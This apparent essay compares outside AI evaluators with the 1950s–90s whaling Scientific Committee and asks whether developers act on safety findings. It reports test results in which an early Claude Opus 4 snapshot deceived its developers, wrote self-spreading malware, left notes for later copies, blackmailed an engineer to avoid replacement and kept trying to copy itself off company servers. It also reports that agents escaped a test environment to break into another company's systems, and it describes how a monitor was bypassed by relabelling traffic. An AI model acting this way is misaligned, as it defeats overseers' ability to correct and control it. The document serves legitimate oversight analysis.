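| Adverse findings with documented uptake in policy | 40 (19% of 211) |
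| Cases of uptake that involved binding action | 1 |

To count as adverse, a finding had to be empirical and point to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which risks or abilities trigger which safeguards. This standard was a good choice because a company cannot easily dismiss a type of danger that the industry calls serious in its own policies. The researchers then applied criteria for significant risk that they had defined beforehand and excluded 32 of the 211 adverse findings.

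A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and was proportionate to the finding. The company also had to document the change publicly and attribute it explicitly. Only 25 of the 179 significant findings received such a response.

The 86% figure is a share of the significant findings, not of everything evaluators reported, and it measures what companies have put on the public record. It also combines the work of very different groups, so it may not hold for each of them. For example, a government institute may have tested a model before release with the developer's help, while an academic may have tested the public version without ever speaking to the company.

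Governments are the other audience for these findings, and their record also looks weak, with one binding action in nearly three and a half years. But the whaling comparison suggests some patience, since the Commission took three years to accept its scientists' figures, and many of the AI findings were well under three years old when the count ended.

### What a missing response can mean

A company that has fixed a flaw has reasons to keep quiet about it. Describing it might help attackers find similar ones, and crediting an outsider could lead people to ask why the company's own testers missed it. The company may also have found the flaw first and so have nobody to credit, or it may have replaced the model in the ordinary course of business with one that doesn't have the flaw.

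A developer might also dispute the finding. OpenAI pointed out in May 2026 that a model's performance depends partly on its "harness", the surrounding setup that lets it use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes. An evaluator whose harness differs from the product's may report a danger that customers would never encounter, or miss one that they would. A company that explained this in public would have answered the finding, and might be right, but under the Belfer Center definition it would still count as making no response because it had changed nothing. The 154 cases can therefore include reasoned refusals, complete silence and unannounced repairs.

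Developers publicly documented acting on 25 of the 179 significant findings. To have acted on half, or 90, they would have to have fixed another 65 without a qualifying public statement, which is about 42 per cent of the remaining 154. That is possible, but nobody outside the companies can know whether they did.

The count may also overstate how well developers respond to findings. A company can announce a fix that does not work. The researchers could also collect only published reports, and developers have some say over what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over it. If companies use that control to keep their worst unanswered findings unpublished, their true record is worse than the count.

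Private reporting could bias the count the other way, because a flaw that an evaluator reports privately and the developer fixes at once may never appear in a published report. Much reporting is private. For example, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in 2026 and also gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a separate confidential report each.

The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way outsiders can attribute and verify. This shortage of evidence is a serious failing even if many of the flaws are gone, because a customer or government that reads about a danger cannot tell whether it is still there.

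### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception, came close to giving a developer a plain no. Anthropic had hired it to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a copy saved before training was complete. Anthropic published the results in its system card for the Claude 4 models, the report on safety tests that a developer issues when it releases a model.

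Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests, the snapshot tried to write self-spreading malware, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. It sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions.

Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe. It judged that these schemes would probably have failed in practice, and it found the snapshot less capable than two earlier versions of Claude at sabotaging other AI models. But the snapshot deceived so often when deception served its goal that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

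Anthropic answered the advice in the same document. It agreed that the behaviour was concerning and said its own staff had already observed similar behaviour. It also objected that most of the tests included an instruction to pursue some goal "at any cost", that none used the ordinary instructions of a helpful assistant, and that details such as a firm called "SocialMedia Co." made the scenarios artificial.

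Anthropic thought most of the trouble arose because the snapshot was far too ready to obey harmful system prompts. System prompts are the standing instructions that a business gives a model before any customer uses it. While investigating, the company discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful ones. Restoring the data helped, but the company also had to change its training in several other ways.

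The fix seems to have worked well on the fault Anthropic had identified. In one of Anthropic's tests, a system prompt told the model to run a medical advice app and help sell sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as previous Claude models.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, with stricter safeguards than it applied to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Those safeguards are mainly meant to prevent theft of the model and its misuse to make weapons, so they did little to address Apollo's worry about deception.

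Anthropic's public release did not go against Apollo's advice, because Apollo had advised against an early snapshot and the company released a later version. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic's in-house use did. Anthropic reviewed records of "actual internal and external pilot usage" while it was assessing the snapshots, so people were using some version of the model before release, though perhaps not the one Apollo had tested.

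Anthropic did not show that the final model would have passed Apollo's tests either, because it had no Apollo results for that version when it published the system card. It relied instead on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, which led it to believe that the behaviour was "roughly in line with other deployed models". A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" not to hire Apollo again for the final version. The commenter still thought that the system card was good overall, and that companies were far worse if they neither admitted such risks nor guarded against them.

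Some of Anthropic's results suggest that a second look would have been worthwhile. In one fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned from company emails that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. In other tests, once the model believed it had begun to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers without permission, it generally continued. Anthropic had trained against this behaviour only very late, and the released model still largely showed it. The company judged that its security would stop any real attempt.

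It is hard to say how much influence Apollo had, because Anthropic already knew of much of the problem and might have made the same repairs without outside help. However, Anthropic published Apollo's advice alongside its own objections in the system card, and acknowledged there that nobody had repeated the tests. Readers can therefore judge the decision for themselves, which they could not do if Apollo had warned the company privately and Anthropic had simply announced a safer model.

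### A repair that nobody has checked

OpenAI has also reported fixing flaws that outsiders found, in this case in a safeguard rather than a new model. For three weeks in July and August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. They set out their results in a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026).

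OpenAI later told METR that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). METR has not checked this. If the patches work, the two researchers had a good deal of influence in a short time. But the Belfer Center test requires the company to document a repair publicly, so a repair fails the test if the public knows of it only because the company told the evaluator.

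### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work for Anthropic also includes criticising the company's own reasoning about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company had rated this risk very low in February.

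Anthropic built its argument from eight claims. It first argued that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It then argued that they were unlikely to have severe hidden character flaws, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. An endorsement on those grounds will not last long, because each new generation of models is more capable than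 the last.

The exercise was fairly light, with METR's reviewers working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or cut any part of it, but did neither. It gave feedback on a draft, after which Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes and kept all their conclusions. The feedback was a reply of sorts, but it led to no changes in Anthropic's safeguards.

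The review also came too late to affect the release of models already in use. The risk report covered the period up to 15 July, and METR published its review three months later. The reviewers were judging the quality of an argument, so they proposed no figure or release date for Anthropic to refuse. Anthropic could leave the criticism unanswered with little consequence, or strengthen the argument in its next report.

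Anthropic had revised earlier documents while METR was reviewing them. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two successive versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and expected the company to update the public text to match the later version. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, and again expected changes to the public text. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the reviewers had some effect on the wording.

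In the second case, Anthropic revised its document during the review without resolving METR's main criticism. In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think that the company had adequately supported its conclusion.

A disagreement in November mattered more in practice. Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR reached this view after a study with far more access to the company's data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment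 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and specifically not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's assessment may have contributed to the announcement, since Anthropic had the right to redact the review and so would have seen it before publication. Or the company may have been moving towards the same decision anyway. Judging by the reasons Anthropic gave, METR had not changed the company's mind about the July models, but it had been asking the right question.

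### How far the two relationships match

The bleak argument's fourth premise is that AI evaluators have the same relationship to developers as the Scientific Committee had to the Commission. This is true in one important respect, because in both cases the party that received the advice also judged whether its own response was enough. Anthropic relied on its own tests to decide that the final Claude Opus 4 no longer behaved as Apollo had feared, much as the whaling governments decided for themselves whether their catch limits rested on scientific findings.

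A developer can agree that a model is unfit for release, retrain it and release the result a few weeks later. The whaling governments could not make fin whales breed faster, so they had to accept a smaller catch or refuse the advice. Because developers can retrain, evaluators may be able to help without a fight over whether to stop. But retraining also makes it harder to recognise when a developer has refused advice, because the evaluator's warning applies to a version that no longer exists. Unless someone repeats the test, only the developer can say whether the new version is better.

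The documented fixes are encouraging, but they were also in the developers' own interest. A model that will promote sham medicine for anyone who asks is a liability to its developer, and OpenAI needs to know when its agents misbehave. The Commission also accepted scientific advice when doing so required little sacrifice, as with the humpback ban of 1963.

A harder test of evaluators' influence would be advice to shelve a finished model that the developer could not quickly repair, while its competitors were releasing theirs. None of these cases comes close to that. Apollo advised against a version that Anthropic was still training, the two researchers at OpenAI examined a monitoring system, and METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its July models was low. Evaluators may well have more day-to-day influence on AI models than the Scientific Committee had on whaling in the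 1950s, but a developer may still overrule them when following their advice would seriously harm its business.

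## Advice weakened before it reaches the decision

An adviser who expects a refusal may ask for less. The decision-maker then has less to refuse, so someone who later counts the refusals may conclude that the two worked well together.

Advisers can anticipate the decision by recommending what they think the decision-maker will accept, even though they think the evidence supports something stronger. They can also exaggerate doubt, presenting a finding as less certain than the evidence makes it, which gives everyone a reason to wait. Both are hard to prove, because the critic has to show that advisers believed something different from what they wrote. A scientist may honestly favour a small step because nobody knows how large a step is needed, or doubt a colleague's result because the evidence for it is weak.

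### A cut the governments might accept

The clearest case of advisers weakening their advice in anticipation of the Commission's response came in 1954. A sub-committee thought the Antarctic fleets might safely take 11,000 to 12,000 blue whale units but recommended 14,500 as a first step. The limit was then 15,500, so the sub-committee asked for a cut of 1,000 units when it believed the limit should fall by 3,500 to 4,500. The Commission eventually cut the limit by 500 for the season in question. Holt concludes that the sub-committee was "playing politics rather than offering objective technical advice".

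The modest request made the governments look better than they deserved. Their limit of 15,000 units for 1955/56 was only 500 above the recommendation, but 3,000 to 4,000 above the catch that the scientists thought sustainable.

The sub-committee also held back on blue whales. Its members generally thought the species needed its own, very low limit, but they made no recommendation because two of the three Norwegians considered such a limit impractical. Diplomats and other politically active delegates had often attended such meetings. In 1955 the Commission restricted the sub-committee to scientists, which should have made frank advice easier.

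In March 1956 a Norwegian professor, P. Ottestad, presented a mathematical study of the fin whale population that convinced the scientists present that it was "declining rather sharply", but their advice did not become much bolder. They worked out what the limits should be if the Commission ever decided to set one for each species: 1,500 blue whales, 1,250 humpbacks and 26,000 fin whales, with any sei whales counted against the fin whale share. In blue whale units that is 1,500 plus 500 plus 13,000, or 15,000 in total, the same as the limit for the season that had just ended. The Dutch scientists, who disputed the decline, did not attend this meeting, so the others alone were responsible for these figures.

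The sub-committee's next two reports were more strongly worded but named no figure. In 1957 the scientists from Britain, France, Japan and Norway conceded that they had "no conclusive proof of a heavy decline", but warned that the catch was "dangerously high" and that the limit had to be lowered. In 1958 the majority again judged that the fin whale population was shrinking and the catch was too large. On humpbacks, the sub-committee was "inclined to think" that 1,250 was about the right number, although the only new data showed one population getting worse.

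When the Commission met in June 1958, governments that wanted a lower limit had no figure from the scientists to propose, and the Netherlands wanted to raise the limit to 16,000. Keeping it at 14,500 therefore looked like the cautious choice, although most of the scientists thought catches at that level were already too high. The limit stayed at 14,500 until the five whaling governments objected.

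A figure would probably not have forced a cut, since the Commission refused the one the Committee of Three supplied in 1963. But after that, anyone could see how far the catch limit exceeded the scientists' figure, and the governments later used the estimates to lower the limit. They could not have measured their progress against a warning that the catch was "too high".

The scientists may also have had no figure they could defend. Ottestad's study relied on a guess that there had originally been 300,000 to 350,000 fin whales. Holt thinks the scientists' task was essentially impossible with the methods of the time, and that the Commission's growing disillusionment with them was perhaps unfair. This is a better excuse for 1957 and 1958 than for 1954, when the sub-committee had a sustainable catch in mind but asked for something else. Holdgate (2007), reviewing Michael Heazle's book *Scientific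 Uncertainty and the Politics of Whaling*, describes the same habit more generally, saying that in its early years the Scientific Committee did not bother to propose quotas that it knew the governments would find too strict.

### Slijper's dissent

The Dutch scientist E. J. Slijper first disagreed with his colleagues at the 1954 meeting. He was not prepared to endorse the figure of 14,500 "whole-heartedly at the moment" and wanted more time to study the matter, though he did not reject the figure. His colleagues told him to come back the next year with more analysis. By 1958 the Dutch delegates insisted that there was too little evidence for any recommendation.

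According to Dorsey, the two sides had the same data but disagreed about what it showed. The majority relied heavily on the ages of the whales in the catch. By 1957 they could also estimate age by counting rings in the waxy plugs of the ears, and the results agreed with those from baleen and ovaries. The Dutch offered other explanations for the falling catches of fin whales.

The results of the 1956/57 season left room for argument about whether whales were becoming scarce. The fleets took 14,745 units, about as many as the year before, but finished on 16 March instead of 4 March. A shortage of whales would explain the delay, but so would the explanations people gave at the time, which were bad weather and the companies' sending 225 catcher boats instead of 257. Two-fifths of the catch also came from a part of the South Pacific that had only recently reopened to whaling, so the total could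 have stayed steady even if whales were declining in the older grounds.

In 1954 the Commission declared that "clear signs of depletion" among fin whales should lead to an immediate and very substantial cut in the catch. A government with a whaling fleet to pay for therefore had much to gain from keeping the question open, since it could avoid the cut as long as the signs stayed unclear. A New Zealand diplomat predicted that the Dutch would hold their position "until their whaling expedition has been sold", a prediction Dorsey calls remarkably accurate.

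The Dutch also seem to have asked for more proof to lower the catch limit than to raise it. In 1958 their government proposed a higher limit, even though its scientists said that the evidence could not support any recommendation. Uncertainty about whether fin whales were declining was no better reason to kill more of them than to kill fewer. Dorsey adds that the Dutch never smeared their opponents or accused them of a hoax.

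Tore Schweder, a Norwegian statistician and member of the Scientific Committee, has made the most serious charge. *Protecting whales by distorting uncertainty* (Schweder, 2001) argues that in the 1950s "one quarter" consistently distorted the uncertainty about fin whales, and that this unduly prolonged the heavy hunting. Elsewhere he calls it scientific misconduct to inject controversy deliberately for non-scientific reasons. Holt wrote a rebuttal when Schweder brought an earlier version of the paper to the Committee in 1992. In his own later history, Holt spreads the blame more widely, faulting the majority for trimming its advice and the whole field for its primitive methods.

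The diplomat's remark is good evidence of what the Dutch government wanted, but weaker evidence of what Slijper believed. A scientist can sincerely hold a view that suits his employer, and a government can choose him because he holds it. Holdgate reports that some national experts appear to have been picked for their views, which would produce doubts that suited their governments without anyone lying.

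Schweder may also overrate the effect of Slijper's dissent. British, Japanese and Norwegian scientists signed the warning of 1957, but their governments still objected to a limit of 14,500 in 1958, so those governments did not need Slijper to persuade them. He probably did more to weaken the sub-committee's reports, because the majority could hardly present a firm figure as agreed science while he was there to contest it. But the 1956 meeting suggests that the majority would have been cautious even without him.

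### The same doubt on the other side

Schweder thinks opponents of whaling later used doubt in the same way. In the 1990s the Scientific Committee developed the Revised Management Procedure, a formula for calculating safe catch limits from survey and catch data. He says a minority of the Committee blocked consensus on it by exaggerating the remaining uncertainty, which helped extend a ban on catches that the whales could have sustained. He argues that the result in both periods was business as usual. He also fears that if governments get used to ignoring science to protect whales, nothing will restrain them if public feeling changes.

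The Commission would do more lasting harm by being too lenient than by being too strict. Uncaught whales remain in the sea and fleets can take some of them later, whereas a population that whalers have nearly destroyed needs decades to recover. A minority that withholds its agreement may also simply be unconvinced. If the Dutch scientists' national interest matters, so does Schweder's, because his country, Norway, lodged an objection to the moratorium.

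Heazle puts the responsibility on governments. In *Scientific uncertainty and the International Whaling Commission*, he points out that before the industry declined in the 1960s, delegates often cited uncertainty as a reason not to lower the Antarctic quotas. By the 1970s, several former whaling nations were citing many of the same uncertainties as a reason to stop commercial whaling. He argues that science can never supply certainty, so policymakers treat scientific advice according to how useful they find it.

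The same scientific uncertainty can support either continuing whaling or stopping it, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose scientists can say only that the largest catch a population can sustain is between 2,000 and 6,000 whales a year, and fleets are taking 4,000. The scientists can't tell whether that catch is safe. If whaling may continue until someone proves it harmful, the catch stays at 4,000, but if it must stop until someone proves it safe, the catch falls to zero.

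On this account, honest scientists can supply a government with all the doubt it needs, which makes Slijper's motives much less important. Heazle may go too far, though. Holdgate summarises the book's thesis as "economics wins every time", and says some scientists who have advised governments will find it unfairly dismissive of their influence. The limits of 1966 and 1967 support their objection, because the Commission chose figures within the range its scientists had given it.

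### The terms on which AI evaluators work

An AI evaluator that wants to test a developer's next model has a reason to anticipate what the developer will tolerate. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers take part voluntarily and have most of the bargaining power over the terms, so assessors "may face implicit pressure" to avoid findings that could lead to them losing access. Bad publicity could also lead assessors to soften their criticism and companies to hide safety problems. Auditors in other fields have similar worries, but mandatory audits and standard contracts protect many of them.

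AI developers' policies let the developers decide whether to use outside evaluation. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising it "as appropriate" and OpenAI as promising it "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one safety framework 25% for outside replication of tests, partly because it offered independent evaluation only where the company deemed it necessary.

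Some evaluators work unpaid at a developer's invitation and others work for a fee. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developer controls the terms in both cases. Unpaid evaluators may still face limits on what they can report, and paid ones may have a conflict of interest. Under the paper's proposal, a separate fund would choose the evaluators and pay them for completing stages of the work, whatever they conclude, so a developer could no longer reward a mild report with another contract.

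Publication is the most openly contested term. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator placed at one company from working at another at the same time. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports, while OpenAI defended its cuts as necessary to protect confidential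 information.

The worry about secrets is reasonable, but the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR observed that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from one Anthropic product, Claude Code. Anyone could relabel an agent's traffic by changing a single setting, and that traffic would then bypass the monitoring. It is hard to explain that flaw without also explaining how part of the system works.

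Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive details, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether the cuts affect its conclusions. Readers still would not see the missing evidence, but they would know when its removal had weakened the case.

Short deadlines can weaken a report even when the evaluator isn't trying to please anyone. Kalkar and colleagues describe "razor-thin" turnaround times that make confident conclusions difficult, and cite an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had slashed the time for testing its models. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators had planned two days on site, but OpenAI agreed to more visits and they spent six, which let them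 clear up questions and address weaknesses in earlier drafts. They still had so much material that they had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

An evaluator in that position will have real doubts and should report them. But a developer that sets the deadline helps create those doubts, even if it doesn't intend to, and may then be able to release its model because nobody has proved it dangerous.

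Government evaluators have political superiors to consider. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the American testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The report raises a concern about the centre's independence, but it is not evidence that anyone changed a test result.

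Critics have also suspected some evaluators of the opposite bias. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes attacks on some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has heavily funded efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI. If those ties distorted the evaluators' work, the evaluators would be more likely to exaggerate a danger than to play it down. The complaint resembles Schweder's about the opponents of whaling, but an evaluator's personal and financial ties do not prove that a finding is distorted, and neither did Slijper's nationality.

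### Looking for softened findings

These accounts describe pressures and incentives, but none documents an AI evaluator toning down a finding to keep its access. Such a case would be hard to detect. Contracts between evaluators and developers are usually private, so *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) relies on outward signs to judge independence. Weakened advice is easier to detect in the whaling case because the scientists left a record of both the catch they thought sustainable and the higher one they recommended, whereas an evaluator that softens a finding before publication leaves only the softened version.

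Some blunt criticism does get published. Anthropic was paying Apollo when Apollo advised against deploying an early Claude Opus 4, and METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate" even though the company could have vetoed the review. But a developer allowed these reports to appear, so they are weak evidence of how often evaluators hold back or how many reports are never published.

METR's wording in that review is a good model for cases where tests cannot rule out a risk. METR gave its best guess, that the risk was low, and separately judged whether the evidence was strong enough to exclude a higher one. Readers can see that the evaluator is not alarmed and that the company has not proved its case. The first judgment alone would have sounded too reassuring, and the second alone could have suggested that METR thought the danger was high.

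The whaling scientists of 1957 also admitted their uncertainty and still gave a judgement, but they did not say how far the catch should fall. An AI evaluator could avoid a similar omission by naming the test result or missing safeguard that would lead it to call a model too risky to release. Evaluators seldom do this, but given their usual remit, that is weak evidence that they soften their advice in anticipation of the developer's reaction. The effect may be much the same as if they did, since the developer can accept every finding and decide for itself how much to change.

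### The case for modest advice

An evaluator that loses access cannot find the next flaw, and a developer may replace it with a more accommodating one. The 1954 sub-committee could have given similar reasons for recommending only a small cut. Governments had appointed its members and could replace them, its methods were new, and a small cut might have made a larger one easier later. This approach seemed to work at first. In 1955 the Commission voted 11 to 3 for a staged reduction, and despite several objections the limit fell to the recommended 14,500 in 1956/57, a year late.

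The scientists had weakened their advice to win a first cut, but no second cut followed, and in 1958 the whaling governments' objections raised the limit back to 15,000. The Committee of Three was much blunter in 1963. The Commission refused its main figure but kept asking for assessments and later relied on them. This suggests that advisers can be frank without losing their role, though it is only one comparison, and the blunter scientists also had better data and a promise from the governments behind them.

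AI evaluators may be easier to replace, because the companies choose who reviews them. Their position would be more secure if they all insisted on the same terms, since a developer could not then switch to a more lenient reviewer. Some have begun to ask for common terms. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for placing evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has also outlined minimum conditions.

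Modest advice does the least harm when the adviser also states the full finding. A sub-committee can recommend 14,500 units as a first step and repeat every year that the whales can probably sustain a catch of no more than 12,000. Governments may still stop at the first step, but they cannot pretend it was enough. The 1957 and 1958 reports gave neither number.

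## Scientific findings and political choices

In 1954 the whaling scientists recommended a larger Antarctic catch than they thought the whales could sustain. Their estimate of the sustainable catch was a finding about what would happen to the whales, which new evidence could show to be wrong. Their recommendation also included a choice about how much income to ask the whaling companies to give up immediately. Evidence can inform such a choice but cannot settle it, because the choice also depends on what people want and how much risk they will accept to get it.

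This difference is central to judging the Commission's later record. From the 1970s, more and more governments wanted catches kept below what the scientists thought the whale populations could sustain, and eventually they wanted commercial whaling to end. The scientists could fairly complain if those governments ignored a finding, but they had no more right than any other citizen to overrule governments that accepted the finding and still wanted lower catches.

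### What "safe" includes

Suppose scientists report that a catch of 2,000 whales a year carries a 5 per cent chance of pushing a population below half its original size within a century. That is a finding, though an uncertain one. Someone still has to decide whether half is the right minimum, whether a 5 per cent chance of falling below it is tolerable, and whether anyone should kill whales for profit at all. A scientist who calls 2,000 a safe catch is relying on answers to those questions as well as on the finding.

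The Whaling Convention settled some political questions for the Scientific Committee. Under Article V, changes to the rules must provide for the "conservation, development, and optimum utilization" of whales. A scientist working under that text can reasonably assume that hunting will be allowed and ask only how much of it whale populations can sustain. Someone who thinks whaling is wrong may find the resulting advice sound but irrelevant to their objection.

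### The advice of 1972

In June 1972 a United Nations environment conference in Stockholm recommended a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. No government voted against it. Just afterwards, the United States took the proposal to the Commission's meeting, where the Scientific Committee advised that "a blanket moratorium on whaling could not be justified scientifically". Goodman describes this as a consensus view. Japan's delegates cited the advice, and the motion failed with four governments in favour, six against and four abstaining.

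The Commission therefore followed its scientists in 1972, but the four governments that voted for the moratorium did not. Britain was one of the four, and the British papers that Sanada studied suggest that at least some of its officials saw no scientific case for a moratorium. Before Stockholm, an official at the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food told a Japanese diplomat that the American proposal was "scientifically groundless", and the ministry's draft instructions told the British delegates to "positively oppose" it. After the Stockholm vote, officials knew more about world opinion but had no new information about whales, and they rewrote the instructions to support the proposal.

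The Americans argued that scientists needed time to learn more about each species. A ministry official called this "really a dishonest plea", because people who waited for complete knowledge would never exploit anything. American officials told the British that the proposal was an "opening bid" to win concessions from the whaling nations. The Americans were presenting a bargaining position as if it followed from gaps in the science.

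The Committee's own sentence also went beyond science. It presumably rested on a finding that some populations could still withstand hunting, so a ban on hunting all of them was not needed to prevent depletion. But whether a measure is justified depends on its aim, and the Committee did not state the aim. This made it easier for Japan's delegates to say that the proposal had "no sound scientific basis whatsoever", as though a government could have no other reason to want it. That was a fair debating point under a treaty that provided for the use of whales, but it did not answer anyone who objected to the killing itself.

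In 1974 the Commission adopted an Australian compromise that divided the work better between governments and scientists. Governments decided that nobody could hunt an over-exploited population, and the Scientific Committee determined which populations were over-exploited. But the Committee also had to define the categories, so its scientists still helped decide how much depletion was too much.

### The moratorium of 1982

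By Goodman's count, governments proposed a moratorium 29 times between 1972 and 1982, and the Commission rejected all but one. Its official reason for adopting that one was that too little was known about whales to be sure that any catch limit was safe. Goodman and J. Morishita pointed out in 2005 that the Scientific Committee had never advised that conservation required a moratorium.

Critics of the decision can cite Article V of the treaty, which says that changes to the rules must rest on scientific findings. No finding called for a limit of zero on every population, and ten years earlier the Committee had advised, by consensus, against a blanket ban. Goodman adds that opponents of whaling reached three-quarters of the votes by recruiting like-minded governments to the Commission from the late 1970s. These new members helped stop whaling under a treaty that earlier members had signed to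 manage it.

Supporters of the moratorium could answer that the scientists had not shown whaling to be safe either, and that an estimate of the sustainable catch does not protect whales if the fleets lie about what they take. Soviet fleets had routinely under-reported their catches and killed threatened species such as humpbacks, and Japanese coastal whalers had under-reported their sperm whale catches. According to Sanada, other whaling nations knew about the illegal Soviet hunting but lacked the evidence to raise it, and talks on placing international observers aboard the ships failed because the Soviet Union kept making trivial objections. Governments that had watched this for years had good reason to put the burden of proof on the whalers.

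The moratorium is better described as a political choice than as the rejection of a finding. A finding that a population can sustain a catch of 1,000 whales does not oblige anyone to take them. With the Antarctic limit of 1963, however, the Commission did reject the scientists' findings, because it had promised to follow them and then allowed a far larger catch of fin whales than they supported. A limit of zero also defeats one of the treaty's aims, the use of whales, as whaling governments could point out, but no survey of whales can show which of two conflicting aims should give way.

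The official reason is harder to defend than the decision. If uncertainty was really the obstacle, better methods ought to have removed it.

### Hammond's resignation

The Commission asked the Scientific Committee for a safe and practical method of setting catch limits. The work took eight years and produced the Revised Management Procedure, which the Committee backed unanimously. Schweder complained that a minority blocked consensus, but this may concern an earlier stage of the work. At its May 1993 meeting in Kyoto, the Commission declined to adopt the procedure.

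Philip Hammond, a British expert on whales, dolphins and seals, resigned as the Committee's chairman but remained a member. "The reasons were nothing to do with science, they were political," he said, according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. He wrote in his resignation letter that the Commission had treated a unanimous recommendation "with contempt", and that morale on the Committee had never been lower. He had spent more than a third of his working time on the Committee in the past year and could no longer justify that to his employer.

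Hammond's best argument was that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium. Governments would still have had to agree on whether whalers could kill humanely and who would check their catches. A government could therefore have accepted the procedure and still voted against every hunt.

Britain's agriculture minister, John Gummer, argued the other side in Parliament three days after the meeting closed (Hansard, 1993). He did not dispute the scientists' work, but said Britain would not formally accept it as a basis for lifting the moratorium until it was also satisfied about inspection and humane killing. Gavin Strang, speaking for the opposition, thought no such conditions could be met because whalers would flout any quota. Glenda Jackson, another opposition member, wanted a permanent ban on all whaling. Gummer rejected this, saying the Commission was "set up to manage whaling,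 not to abolish it".

Peter Taylor, who belonged to a group of independent environmental scientists, also replied to Hammond in a letter to the same newspaper, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*. He asked whether adopting the procedure would not have been "just as much a political act" as refusing it. It would have been, since only governments could adopt it. Taylor also disputed the science. He wrote that outside scientists could hardly follow the procedure, that its safety was not yet established beyond the Committee, and that the science of sustainable yields could not deal with several species at once. Those objections concern the scientific finding, and further research could have tested them. On such points, the unanimous view of a committee of about 100 scientists from countries on both sides of the dispute deserves more weight than a short letter.

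Taylor had a stronger argument in saying that the scientists might have given the right answer to the wrong question. Under the procedure, nobody could hunt a population that had fallen below 54 per cent of its natural level, and quotas would let populations climb above 70 per cent. Computer simulations can test whether the formula is likely to achieve this, but they cannot show that 70 per cent is enough whales or that people are entitled to the rest.

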